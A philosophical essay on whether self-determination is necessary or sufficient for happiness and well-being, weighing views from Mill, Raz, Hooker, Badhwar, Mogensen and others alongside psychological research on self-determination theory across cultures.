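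A condition that applies to happiness but not to suffering also needs a justification. The natural justification is that suffering is bad for any creature that feels it, whatever its values and even if it has none. But Sumner also says that enjoyment is good for animals, even though they lack autonomy. It would be strange if a dog's contentment counted in full and the servant's counted for nothing. Unlike a dog, she could have judged her life by her own standards, and her family took that from her. This is a good reason to think she has lost something important, but it does not make her contentment worthless.

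## The view that living well is determining one's own life

The indoctrinated servant is content, yet her family seems to have taken something important from her. One explanation is that running one's own life is part of living well. Sumner uses autonomy only to decide whether a person's satisfaction counts. Other writers treat self-determination as a good in its own right, or define happiness or well-being in terms of it.

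### Mill on individuality

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. A person has it when she works out her own plan of life instead of adopting one from custom or from the people around her. Mill argues that individuality is good for the person who has it, and he thinks society benefits too, because people who try unusual ways of living show everyone else which ones work.

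People differ in what they enjoy and what hurts them, so a way of life that suits one person can be a burden to another. Mill compares this to getting a coat, which won't fit unless it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse. He also thinks that judgement and self-control, like muscles, grow only with use, and that people use them when they make choices. Someone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only the ability to imitate.

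The argument about fit makes choice a means to a suitable life, so anything else that reliably produced such a life could replace it. If the servant's household understood her temperament perfectly, it could give her a life that suited her as well as any she would have chosen. The argument about exercise is harder to answer, because nobody else can use her judgement for her. But it doesn't settle whether well-developed judgement is good for her or only makes her more admirable. Mill admits that other people might guide a man along a good path and keep him out of harm's way without his using these powers, and asks what he would then be worth as a human being. The servant could accept that she is less admirable than she might have been and still deny that she is worse off.

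Mill goes further in one passage, writing that if a person has a reasonable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is the best "because it is his own mode." This suggests that self-direction is part of a good life, which is hard to reconcile with hedonism unless Mill means that living in one's own way is itself a pleasure. Either way, he does not claim that individuality is enough, since he counts it as one element among several. The freedom that *On Liberty* defends also covers only what people do "at their own risk and peril", so it does not extend to the cruel ruler.

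Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, describes a case close to Mill's perfect tailor. Florence is a horse on a nature reserve, and a devoted ranger has planned every minute of her day so that she always gets what she wants. She is very content, but she never decides how, when or whether to satisfy a desire. Wilcox thinks her life still lacks something, because the opportunity to determine the course of one's life is good in itself, even in some cases where it makes one less content.

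Wilcox adds that in the wild Florence would have formed more particular desires, such as to swim in one lake or to keep company with one horse and not another. The ranger cannot satisfy desires she never formed, so her life seems poorer. But this weakens the example, because a desire theorist can say that she is missing out on further satisfactions. To test whether choice matters apart from satisfied desires, we would have to give Florence an equally rich set of desires and have the ranger satisfy them all, and it is then less obvious that she lacks anything.

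Even if Wilcox is right, his theory treats self-determination as only one constituent of well-being, alongside contentment. Florence the horse is content without self-determination, so the example counts against the claim that happiness requires it, if a horse can be happy in the relevant sense.

### Goertzel's definition of happiness

Goertzel connects self-determination and happiness more tightly. He suggests that one version of happiness is the state of a volitional mind, one that can make choices, when its own free choices determine enough of its destiny. He was discussing a proposal by Rafal Smigrodzki, a fellow member of an internet mailing list, that ethics should look for rules that people will accept. Goertzel wanted to show that a community that accepts its own rules will be happy.

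He thinks the definition follows almost immediately from the ideas of happiness and choice. With the unstated steps filled in, his reasoning is:

1. Happiness is what a mind wants.
2. A mind with enough control over its destiny will choose what it wants.
3. So such a mind will make the choices that maximise its happiness.
4. So happiness is the state of a mind that determines enough of its destiny by free choice.

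Step (1) may use "happiness" as a name for whatever a mind wants, in which case the argument is not about a felt state. Or it may mean that the felt state is what every mind wants most, which seems false. Raibley discusses Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She chose her life and got what she wanted, but she is not happy, because her work leaves her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She knows she could be happy as a teacher or a painter, but she would not give up her position for any amount of happiness.

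A mind that does want happiness above everything can still misjudge what will bring it. A man might move abroad for the sunshine and find that he misses his brothers. Goertzel grants that minds often accept rules that are bad for them by their own standards, out of ignorance, stupidity or self-delusion, and he therefore asks for a community whose knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness keep increasing. This requirement would help the man, but it makes happiness depend on knowledge as well as choice. It would not help Claudia, who has made no mistake.

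The step from (3) to (4) is the weakest part of the argument. Even if everyone who directs their own life becomes happy, it does not follow that happiness *is* directing one's own life, or that nobody can be happy in another way. Everyone who wins a large lottery prize becomes rich, but plenty of people are rich without winning one. So even if the other steps were sound, the argument would show that self-determination is enough for happiness but would not support the claim that it is necessary. The servant could want the life that her household gives her and be happy in it.

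The word "enough" also needs explaining. The definition is circular if "enough control" means as much control as a mind needs to be happy.

### Why Goertzel values happiness and choice separately

Goertzel bases his own ethics on a principle he calls Voluntary Joyous Growth, not on this definition. The principle is to maximise happiness, growth and choice. He first considers maximising happiness alone, but rejects this because the best possible universe might then be an unending wave of orgasmic joy with no life or intelligence. He therefore adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe.

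If only happiness and growth mattered, a powerful being would still be allowed to painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and put better ones in their place. Goertzel adds choice partly to prevent this, since valuing choice gives a reason to help such minds instead of replacing them. He also wants people to be free to choose unhappiness or stagnation. None of the three values is absolute, so they have to be weighed against one another, including when one being's will conflicts with another's.

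This principle fits badly with the definition of happiness as determining one's own destiny. Under that definition, a person who freely chose unhappiness and got it would be happy. Goertzel needs happiness and choice to be separate goods to say that people may sacrifice one for the other.

Goertzel separates them again when he considers a rival principle that puts choice first and uses happiness and growth only to settle conflicts between minds. Suppose every mind decides to live alone in a simulated world, playing video games of its own choosing. Their choices would never conflict, so happiness and growth would never be considered. The minds could make themselves unhappy and refuse to develop forever, and the rival principle would give no reason to regret it. Goertzel counts this against putting choice first. On his preferred principle, their unhappiness and stagnation would still be bad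 even though the minds chose them.

The example counts against the claim that self-determination is enough for happiness, because the players have as much control over their lives as anyone could and may still be unhappy. It is less useful as evidence about well-being, since Goertzel is judging whole universes and may dislike this one mainly because so little new happens in it. A player who loved playing the same game for eternity would contribute nothing to growth, but her life might be going well for her.

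### Success by one's own values

Some contemporary philosophers, including Raibley, hold that well-being depends on what a person does with her values, not only on whether she was free to choose. On his account, valuing something is more than wanting it. A woman values her friendship with her sister if she has a lasting fondness for it for its own sake, sees that fondness as part of who she is and wants to be, and treats it as a reason for acting. The fondness must also shape her feelings and decisions, and she must know what the friendship is really like.

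On Raibley's theory, it is directly good for her to realise such a value knowingly through her own activity, and directly bad for her to fail. How good or bad it is depends on how much the value matters to her at the time. Suppose you meet a sick stranger on a train, hope that he recovers, and never hear of him again. A simple desire theory implies that his recovery benefits you because it satisfies your desire, whereas Raibley's theory implies that it doesn't, because you did nothing to bring it about.

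The American philosopher Valerie Tiberius defends a similar view, that our lives go well to the extent that we fulfil our values over the long term (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*). Each person sets her own standards of success. But Tiberius counts only "appropriate" values, which she defines as those "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person" (quoted in Fabian 2023, *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*).

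This view clearly implies that the life of the girl whose implant has kept her cheerful since birth is going poorly, however happy she is. She never makes a decision, so she realises little or nothing through her own agency.

The servant, by contrast, raises her children and looks after the garden, and if she values them in Raibley's sense, she is realising her values every day. She did not choose her husband or the house, but that does not matter, because Raibley requires only that a person make some causal contribution. The theory therefore requires some agency for well-being, but much less than directing one's life. Because it is a theory of well-being, it does not show that anyone needs self-determination to be happy.

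In a joint handbook chapter, Raibley and Tiberius propose that the most essential part of well-being is having personal values and realising them through one's own agency. They also think it directly good for a person to care about things in an unconflicted way, so that her motives, judgements and feelings agree. The University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026) reports Raibley's practical advice to pick values that suit one's temperament and make sense given one's resources, background and culture. This is sensible for somebody with several good options, but the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife whom Sen described come close to following it already by caring only about what they can get. A defender could reply that such people have not really found values that suit them, but would then need a way to judge what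 would suit them in better circumstances.

### Autonomous people whose lives go badly

Self-determination is still not enough for flourishing, because a person can choose her values freely and fail to realise them. Raibley describes a dissident from a privileged family who cares about democratic reform more than anything else. She protests in public, knowing that she will probably spend years in prison. Suppose she loses her health and her friends, and the protest achieves nothing. She has acted on her own values, but Raibley's theory implies that her failure to bring about reform is bad for her in itself, in addition to the misery of prison.

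Someone who thinks self-determination is enough might reply that the dissident no longer determines her life, since the government does. That is true of her years in prison. But suppose two farmers each put everything into a farm of their own, and one prospers while the other loses his crops to drought. It would be odd to call the second farmer less self-determined when only the weather differed. If self-determination includes success, it depends partly on luck, and the claim that it is enough for flourishing becomes much less interesting.

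Claudia is a harder case because she has succeeded. The theory as first stated implies that she is doing rather well, since she is realising most of the values that matter to her. Raibley regards this as a mistake and revises the theory to say that a person fares well to the degree that her life resembles that of an agent who functions robustly. Such an agent realises her values and has the health, happiness and good sense to keep doing so. Her values are consistent with one another, and she adjusts them in response to evidence, including evidence about how her pursuits make her feel.

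Raibley admits that even this is not enough to give the right answer about Claudia. She ignores the evidence of her own misery, but she may follow the markets closely and manage her stress so well that she remains a very effective lawyer. He therefore adds that a person's values should conflict little with her drives and emotions. Claudia's values clash with an emotional nature she cannot easily change, and he thinks the clash itself is harmful.

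This seems right about Claudia, though it is not clear that the clash explains it. If a pill made her enjoy the work, both the conflict and her anxiety would disappear without any change in her values. The anxiety, rather than the clash, may have been what was bad for her all along. Raibley can reply that his theory counts happiness and emotional health as direct parts of well-being, so he does not have to choose between the two explanations.

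A defender of sufficiency might adopt the revised theory and say that self-determination, properly understood, is robust functioning, so Claudia fails to flourish because she is not fully self-determined. But Raibley's model includes physical health and a normal lifespan, and a woman with a painful illness can direct her life as well as a healthy woman can. Expanding the term to cover the whole model would protect the sufficiency claim by including most of the other ingredients of a good life in the definition. In the ordinary sense of directing one's life by one's own values, Claudia is self-determined, and her life is not going especially well.

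### An agent that nothing can benefit

The lives of the dissident and Claudia could at least have gone better for them. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that an agent could be fully autonomous without having any well-being at all. His example is Artemis, who may be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, reliably judges what is worth doing, and acts on her judgements. She is well-informed, and no one has manipulated her. But she has no emotions or moods and feels no pleasure or pain.

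The cruel ruler arguably fails a more demanding standard of autonomy, which requires responding to reasons, because he does not respond to the reasons against cruelty. Artemis meets this standard, since Mogensen stipulates that she does respond to reasons. Someone who thinks self-determination is enough for living well therefore cannot dismiss her case on that ground.

One might doubt that Artemis could act at all without feelings to move her. Mogensen replies with the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he finds switched off. The man does not enjoy doing this or think it will do any good. The urge explains his behaviour but does not make it sensible. A belief that turning on the radio would do some good could make it sensible, and Artemis can have such beliefs.

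The other half of Mogensen's argument is that nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings. He points out that most theories of well-being imply this. Hedonism obviously does, and so does Tiberius's theory, because she thinks values consist partly of dispositions to feel. Even objective theories often list goods that involve feeling, such as loving relationships and the appreciation of beauty. He thinks these theories rest on the idea that what is good for someone must resonate with her, and nothing resonates with Artemis.

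Dale Dorsey, who also holds that well-being consists in realising one's values, disagrees. His example is Stan, a lawyer so burnt out that he feels nothing at the thought of moving to a small town near his family, although he judges that the move would be good for him. Dorsey says that Stan still values the move. Mogensen answers that burnout is only hiding Stan's positive feelings. He asks us to imagine instead that the city energises Stan and small-town life makes him glum whenever he tries it. Stan is then plausibly wrong about what would be good for him.

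But in Mogensen's version, Stan's feelings count against the move, whereas Artemis has no feelings that oppose her judgements. If she spends a century restoring a forest because she judges it worth doing, and the forest burns down, something bad may have happened to her. Railton's requirement that a person find her own good at least somewhat compelling does not settle the matter either, because Artemis might find the forest compelling in judgement without feeling anything about it.

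Mogensen also accepts that a few philosophers count rational self-government as a good for the person who has it, and he cannot show that Artemis is incapable of it. On their view she has some well-being, but that would not make her life a flourishing one. She has no pleasure and cannot love anyone or delight in anything, so her life would count as good only on a theory that gives self-government enormous weight. She is also a problem for Goertzel's definition, since she determines her own destiny but cannot be happy.

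Mogensen still thinks we owe autonomous beings respect whether or not anything can benefit them, and that it would be wrong to kill Artemis to give a hamster a treat. The distinction between respecting someone and benefiting them applies to people too. If you secretly put meat in your vegan housemate's stew because you are worried about her health, you wrong her, even if she never finds out and is healthier for it.

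The same may be true of the indoctrinated servant. When we feel that her family took something from her, we may be responding to the wrong they did her, whether or not it made her life worse. To separate the wrong from its effect on her life, we can imagine an equally content woman who lives by an old custom that nobody imposes or thinks to question. If she still seems to be missing something, the explanation cannot be that somebody wronged her.

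## The view that a good life needs worthwhile aims

The contented woman who lives by an old custom has never wanted a different life, and nobody has kept one from her. An objective theorist can still say she is missing something that would be good for her. Objective theorists disagree about which things are good for people, but many include self-determination, and some add that it benefits a person only if she uses it to do something worthwhile.

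### Aristotle's function argument

The best-known argument for an objective theory comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle asks what happiness is, but his word for it, *eudaimonia*, means living well. He does not use it simply to describe someone's state of mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Aristotle's Ethics*), so his conclusion is about well-being.

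People want honour and pleasure partly because they expect these things to make them happy, but nobody wants happiness for the sake of something else. Aristotle thinks everyone can accept this without agreeing on what happiness is. To find out, he looks for the function, or characteristic work, of a human being:

1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's does in playing well.
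2. Human beings have a function.
3. That function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and animals also perceive, so what remains is activity that follows reason.
4. To do something well is to do it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue.
5. Therefore the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", over a complete life.

Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021) describes two comparisons that support Aristotle's claim that human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have functions, as do eyes and hands, and Aristotle thinks it would be absurd if human beings had none. But a tanner has a function because other people want leather, and an eye has one because the rest of the body needs to see. It is much less clear who or what needs a human being to perform a function.

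A different problem with step (1) is that what makes something good of its kind may differ from what is good for it. A sheepdog that works in all weathers until it collapses is an excellent sheepdog, but it might have a better life lying by the fire. Aristotle needs what makes someone a good human being to be the same as what is good for that person, and the comparison with flute-players does not show that it is.

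If the argument succeeds, it gives self-direction an important place in well-being, since people use reason to guide themselves. But well-being also requires using reason well and having some luck. Aristotle says nobody would call a virtuous man happy while he suffered the greatest misfortunes, "unless he were maintaining a thesis at all costs." Friends, wealth and power also matter, because someone without them has few opportunities to act well.

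On its own, the argument does not show that the cruel ruler is living badly. He may be very good at reasoning about how to keep power, and none of the five steps establishes that justice is one of the excellences of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a common complaint and offers two readings of Aristotle's position. He may have thought that nobody can argue a person into caring about justice, since he says his students must already have been brought up well. Or he may have meant the argument only as an outline, and relied on his later discussions of the particular virtues to explain why each belongs in a good life.

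In *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, Kraut (2013) defends an Aristotelian view of well-being that starts from particular goods. He rejects Sumner's rule that a theory of well-being must not pick out some kinds of human life as better for people than others, but he agrees that many kinds of life are good. He thinks that if we list the things that are good for people, broadly enough to cover all these lives, we will find that the flourishing of our natural capacities unites the items on the list.

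A fisherman, a judge and a mother of six use very different abilities, and on this view all three can live well. So can the woman who lives by custom, if her days call for skill, memory and affection, although she may never have used her ability to judge how to live. But a torturer who can tell from a man's face what he fears most has also developed a human ability. A theory of this kind needs a reason not to count that as flourishing, and the reason can't simply be that cruelty is wrong.

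### Happiness in a worthwhile life

In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, Badhwar (2014) defines well-being as happiness in a worthwhile life, which directly rules out well-being for the torturer. Great misfortune can make a worthwhile life unhappy, and a person with bad values can be happy without living a very worthwhile life.

According to Badhwar, a worthwhile life requires autonomy, which she defines as the disposition to think for oneself about important matters, and "reality-orientation", the disposition to seek the truth about such matters and live by it. Autonomy in her sense is therefore necessary for well-being but not for happiness, since she allows that people can be happy in lives that are not worth much.

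In her theory, people have well-being only if their values are good and they both approve of those values and enjoy living by them. A gifted pianist who hates playing, for example, gains no well-being from her talent, and a torturer gains none from his contentment.

But Badhwar doesn't define either of her two traits in terms of kindness or justice. A torturer might think for himself, care about the truth and know a great deal about human life. To show that he cannot have both traits, Badhwar must also claim that anyone who understood the important facts about human life would see that cruelty is bad and stop being cruel. Without this claim, her verdict on bad values needs separate support.

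### Whether choosing a cruel aim does a person any good

Two sisters, Ruth and Helen, inherit the same amount of money. Each thinks for a year about what to do with it, and nobody pressures either of them. Ruth opens an evening school for adults who never learned to read. Helen sets out to ruin a shy neighbour because she enjoys watching him suffer. She gets him fired and turns his friends against him. Both sisters succeed, and both are pleased with what they have done.

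Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, would say that Ruth's choice contributed to her well-being and Helen's did not. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to plan it, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the second condition with a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to survive. Nobody controls the man, but he has nothing significant to decide. Both sisters meet all three conditions. But Raz also holds that "autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". Wall examines this thesis in detail in *Autonomy and Options*.

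Raz's reason is that people pursue their goals because they believe them to be worthwhile. Suppose a man devotes himself to counting pebbles on a beach. Raz thinks he must see something good in it. If there is nothing good in it, he wants to count pebbles only because he wrongly believes it is worthwhile, and succeeding does him no good. By the same reasoning, if Helen thinks ruining her neighbour is worthwhile, she is mistaken, and succeeding does not benefit her.

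This explanation fits Helen only if she is mistaken about her project's worth. She may know that it is worthless and want to carry it out anyway. Wall thinks Raz is largely right about the pebbles, but he allows that someone might want to count them without seeing any reason to, and that getting what he wants might then benefit him a little. A subjective theorist would say the same about Helen.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks choosing has some value in itself. In a passage that Wall quotes from *Perfectionism* (1993), he points out that a person who chooses between options brings about one and blocks the others. If Ruth could have bought a yacht or retired to Spain, she is responsible for not doing those things as well as for opening the school. Someone who opened the same school because she had no alternative would be responsible for less. Choice thus makes a person "more widely active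 and practically efficacious", which Hurka considers good.

That reasoning doesn't depend on Ruth's having chosen well. Helen also brought about one option and blocked several others, so the reasoning seems to give her choice the same value. Hurka could accept this and still think that Helen's life is going badly, if a cruel aim does her more harm than the choosing does her good. The disagreement with Raz is about whether the choosing does her any good at all.

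We can test which of them is right by comparing Helen with a woman who does the same things under hypnosis and enjoys them just as much. Many people would feel sorrier for the hypnotised woman, which suggests that choosing matters even when the choice is cruel. But they may pity her because the hypnotist has wronged her. If a brain tumour gave her the same compulsion instead, some people would still pity her more than Helen, though perhaps mainly because she is ill. The comparison therefore gives Hurka only a little support.

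*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) concludes that Raz's thesis is too strong, and so is his further claim that bad options make no difference to the value of autonomy. Wall rejects the second claim because someone who deliberately turns down a bad option may be more autonomous for having had it. For example, an accountant who could easily have stolen from her clients but decided against it has shaped her life in a way that an accountant with no access to the money has not.

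Wall also argues that an immoral choice can benefit the person who makes it, because people sometimes pursue good things in bad ways. He takes an example from Bernard Williams, based loosely on the painter Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Leaving them is wrong, but the paintings are worth making, and Wall thinks the choice could make Gauguin's life better for him. He adds that the same paintings would have benefited Gauguin more if he had made them without wronging anyone. Wall reads Raz's thesis as compatible with this, since Gauguin is pursuing something good.

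This defence does not help Helen, because nothing worthwhile is left in her project once the cruelty is set aside. It may help the cruel ruler. If he terrorises his subjects to build aqueducts and libraries, he is in the same position as Gauguin, and some of his choices may be good for him. But if he wants the terror for its own sake, the defence fails for him as it does for Helen.

*Autonomy and Orthonomy* reaches Raz's conclusion more directly. It argues that if autonomy is equally compatible with good and bad actions, it is hard to see why anyone should treat it as an ideal. The paper therefore adopts the stronger kind of reason-based account, on which Helen is not fully autonomous if she is blind to the reasons against cruelty. Raz does not need this claim, because he can agree that she is running her own life and deny only that this does her any good.

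Raz does not think that everyone needs autonomy to flourish, either. Penner's *Taking Raz Seriously* quotes his remark about autonomy in a society organised around individual choice: "there is no other way to prosper in such a society." Someone who has to find her own job, home and husband will do badly if she cannot make decisions. The woman who lives by custom belongs to a society that does not require such decisions of her, so Raz can allow that her life is going well. Self-determination would then be necessary for flourishing in some societies but not in others.

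### Hooker's list

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker argues for five goods: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. He tests each candidate by imagining two lives for the same person that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of that good. If that life is better for her, he asks whether the good itself or something that came with it best explains why.

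Hooker calls a person autonomous when she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her values, and she has considered those values at least once. The woman who lives by custom has never considered hers, so she lacks autonomy. A more autonomous life seems better to Hooker than a less autonomous one. To test whether this is only because free people tend to have more pleasure, friends or achievements, he compares two lives that are equal in all the other goods and differ only in autonomy. He thinks we can imagine such lives because freedom also brings missed opportunities, ruined friendships and failed projects. If the freer life still seems better, autonomy is an element of well-being.

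This deals with the alternative explanation, but the argument still depends on the initial impression that the freer life is better. A hedonist will either not share that impression or attribute it to the benefits that choosing usually brings.

Hooker finds the two-lives test inconclusive for moral goodness, so he uses a test he calls the sympathy test. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or who never achieve anything, unless something else makes up for it. This sympathy makes sense only if we think their lives are worse *for them*. But a person's failure to live a morally good life does not make us feel sorry for them, possibly because we don't really believe that moral goodness is an element of well-being.

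Another is that we are too angry with wrongdoers to pity them. Hooker replies that blame and sympathy can go together, since a person can blame herself for something and also be sorry for the harm she has done herself. He therefore tentatively leaves moral goodness off the list. The reply is reasonable, but cases in which people blame someone they love may count against his view. A mother whose son has become a rich and cheerful gangster may grieve for him as well as for his victims. If she is sorry that he has become cruel, and not just afraid that he will end up in prison, she sees his wickedness as bad for him.

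Hooker does count living morally as a significant achievement, so a wicked person lacks it. How much worse this makes his life depends on what else he has achieved, because Hooker thinks each further instance of a good adds less to a life than the one before. Hooker uses this idea to show that friendship is not just a kind of achievement. If it were, a first friendship would add little to a life already full of achievements, when in fact it would add a great deal.

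Hooker does not apply the same test to moral goodness, but one could. A celebrated architect might have loyal friends and wide learning, yet have always treated his servants brutally. If becoming decent would greatly improve his life for him, apart from any pleasure or friendship it brought, then moral goodness is a separate element after all. If it would be just one more achievement among many, Hooker is right. It is hard to be confident either way.

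If Hooker's list is correct, a wicked life can have every element on it, though he does not draw this conclusion himself. Helen has autonomy by his definition, since her choices reflect values she has considered. She may also have close friends, know a good deal about history and have built a successful business. Hooker argues only for the value of "innocent" pleasure, so her enjoyment of the neighbour's suffering may not count, but she can enjoy music and good food as much as anyone. We can condemn a cruel life on an objective theory only if the theory includes moral goodness or requires the person's aims to be worthwhile.

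Hooker rejects the view that a good life needs worthwhile aims. Raz thinks that well-being consists in the successful pursuit of worthwhile goals, so a passing pleasure benefits a person only if it fits into her activities. On Raz's view, the sight of a rose can add to the well-being of a flower lover, but not of someone with no interest in flowers. Hooker asks us to imagine a man, Ajay, who starts having a delicious drink every night before bed. Ajay pursues his goals exactly as he did before, but he seems slightly better off.

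Hooker also thinks a friendship can benefit a woman who never chose it and resented it for years. She may realise late in life that it was the best thing she had, and this would be true even if she never realised it. Hooker concludes that each element does a person some good even without the others. That means autonomy is not strictly necessary for well-being. The woman who lives by custom can gain a great deal from her friends and pleasures, though Hooker would say her life could be better still.

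### Admirable lives and good lives

The main objection to all these theories is that a life can be admirable without being good for the person living it. Badhwar discusses Sumner's version, in which an honest and generous man may see his dreams come to nothing, his wife leave him for a neighbour and his false friends take his money. A genius may die without ever having had a drinking companion. Both are admirable, but neither is doing well. Sumner concludes that how good a life is for someone has no necessary connection with moral or human excellence.

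Badhwar answers that the examples show only that excellence is not enough for well-being. Excellence could still be necessary, and her own theory also requires happiness. She is right, but the objection is harder to meet when it concerns a happy person who is not admirable. Helen, for example, is healthy, prosperous and amused. Badhwar says that Helen lacks well-being, and a critic will ask what Helen is missing that would be good for *her*.

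Badhwar answers that well-being is a person's highest good, and the highest good has to be complete. Many people have wanted from an early age to live a life that is worth living as well as pleasant, and a life without worth leaves that wish unsatisfied. This argument is persuasive for people who have the wish. But Helen may never have had it, in which case Badhwar has to say that Helen lacks something she does not want and would not enjoy. An objective theorist can say that, but it is in tension with Badhwar's claim that good things benefit a person only if she takes some joy in them.

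Sumner also asks who should decide which lives are worthwhile. Badhwar replies that if there are objective standards, anyone who knows them can judge. It would usually be rude to tell a man that his central aims are worthless, or that he is a coward, but that does not make the judgement false. Her theory also does not justify anyone in taking over his life, because nobody can force another person to think for himself.

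Badhwar has her own argument against subjective theories. Suppose a man's deepest value is keeping members of a certain group out of decent jobs. On a subjective theory, his life may go well if he succeeds, yet the rest of us have reason to hope he fails. Badhwar takes this to count against the theory. But we can hope this for the sake of the people he would exclude, which gives us no reason to think success would be bad for him.

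The objection applies to autonomy as well as to the individuality that Mill praised. Hooker's sympathy test offers a way to check, because we can admire autonomy without feeling sorry for people who lack it. Most of us feel sorry for a woman whose husband makes all her decisions against her will, but it is less clear that we feel sorry for the contented woman who lives by custom. If we don't, that is some evidence that autonomy would not have made her life better, though Hooker warns that a lack of sympathy can have other causes.

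## What psychological studies show about choice and happiness

People disagree about whether the imaginary woman who lives contentedly by custom lacks anything, but psychologists have asked real people how free they feel and how happy they are. Much of this research belongs to self-determination theory, founded by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. The theory includes a claim very similar to the necessity claim, and two recent papers test it directly.

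### What self-determination theory claims

According to Deci and Ryan (2000), people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, competence (feeling able to do things well) and relatedness (feeling close to other people). A need in this sense is something people suffer without, even if they have never wanted it, as with vitamins. Deci and Ryan argue that autonomy is such a need because, although countless people are psychologically healthy without much power or many possessions, it is impossible to imagine a healthy person whose need for autonomy has gone unmet (quoted in Ding and Kuvaas, 2025, *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*).

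This claim is about healthy development, which includes more than happiness. Ding and Kuvaas explain that the theory's supporters think true well-being means using one's abilities and energy in a meaningful life. A supporter could therefore accept that the contented servant is happy but deny that she is flourishing.

The theory defines a person as autonomous when she acts willingly and feels that what she does is her own. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish this from independence, which means not relying on other people. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies* gives two examples. A patient with a deadly illness can follow her doctors' orders and still feel autonomous. A hard-working executive may look independent but feel controlled, because his self-worth depends entirely on his success.

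Autonomy in this sense also does not depend on having many options. A shopper with thirty jams to choose from is no more autonomous than a shopper with three, so if the thirty jams make her miserable, that does not count against the theory.

This definition is close to Frankfurt's account, in which a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. It implies that the servant who tried living in town and then joined the household because she preferred it is autonomous, even though other people make her decisions. The indoctrinated servant may also be autonomous under this definition if she does her work gladly.

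### What the questionnaires ask

Psychologists measure autonomy by asking people how far they agree with statements about their lives. One widely used questionnaire comes from Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*. It has four statements about satisfaction of the need for autonomy and four about its frustration, and people rate each from 1 (completely untrue) to 5 (completely true). These are three from each group:

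| Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|
| "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake" | "I feel forced to do many things I wouldn't choose to do" |
| "I feel my choices express who I really am" | "I feel pressured to do too many things" |
| "I feel I have been doing what really interests me" | "My daily activities feel like a chain of obligations" |

All of them are about how a person feels. An indoctrinated servant who loves her work might agree with everything on the left and nothing on the right. A researcher would then record her as happy and highly autonomous, and count her as evidence for the theory. The same goes for the woman whose family secretly blocked every career and husband except the ones she "chose".

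Deci and Ryan's followers can reply that indoctrination usually leaves traces. In their theory, pressure that people put on themselves frustrates autonomy as much as pressure from others does, so a servant who obeys out of guilt should score low on autonomy. This is a fair point about the guilty servant, but it doesn't apply to one who obeys gladly. We can learn from the surveys whether people who *feel* self-determined are happier, but not whether people who really direct their own lives are. This difference matters most in the cases that philosophers argue about.

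### Autonomy and well-being in different cultures

Some psychologists, including Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, have argued that autonomy is a value of Western, individualist societies and benefits people elsewhere less. If they are right, autonomy is hardly a basic human need.

Chirkov, Kaplan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, studied 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They expected customs to differ between countries, but expected people everywhere to be better off if they followed those customs for their own reasons rather than because of social pressure. The results supported the second expectation in all four countries, for both men and women.

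This measure, unlike Hooker's, counts the woman who lives by custom as autonomous if she values the custom. The study is also weak evidence about happiness in particular. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, excludes the paper by Chirkov and colleagues because they used no valid measure of happiness.

Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru, using half of the sample to develop their questionnaire and half to test their hypotheses. Students whose need for autonomy was better satisfied tended to be more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.59) and to have fewer symptoms of depression (−0.41). A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Differences in felt autonomy account statistically for about a third of the differences in life satisfaction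 (0.59 squared is about 0.35). Autonomy still predicted life satisfaction after the researchers took account of the other two needs, family income, and satisfaction with health and money. They found no significant differences between the countries.

But the results are similar across countries partly because of how the researchers built the questionnaire. They dropped two statements, "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" and "I feel free to do things my own way", because Chinese students' answers did not fit the pattern found elsewhere. They suspected that these phrases suggest independence in Chinese, which is a good reason to drop them from a measure of willingness. Yet having a real say is much closer to directing one's own life than doing what interests one is, so the first dropped statement bears directly on the servant.

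Chen, Vansteenkiste and Beyers (2013) found no significant relation between Chinese adolescents' well-being and how independently they made decisions. But teenagers who let their parents decide may expect to make their own decisions later, so the result is weak evidence about adults who never will.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether autonomy benefits only people who care about it. In a study of 324 Chinese and 359 Belgian students, feeling autonomous predicted well-being just as well among those who considered autonomy less important. If that holds generally, the servant may lose something by lacking autonomy even though she does not value it. But hardly anyone in the study valued autonomy as little as she does. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Belgians rated its importance at 4.54 on average and the Chinese at 4.38, so even students who considered it less important usually thought it fairly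 important. The Chinese students' answers about autonomy were also rather inconsistent across statements, which makes their scores less reliable.

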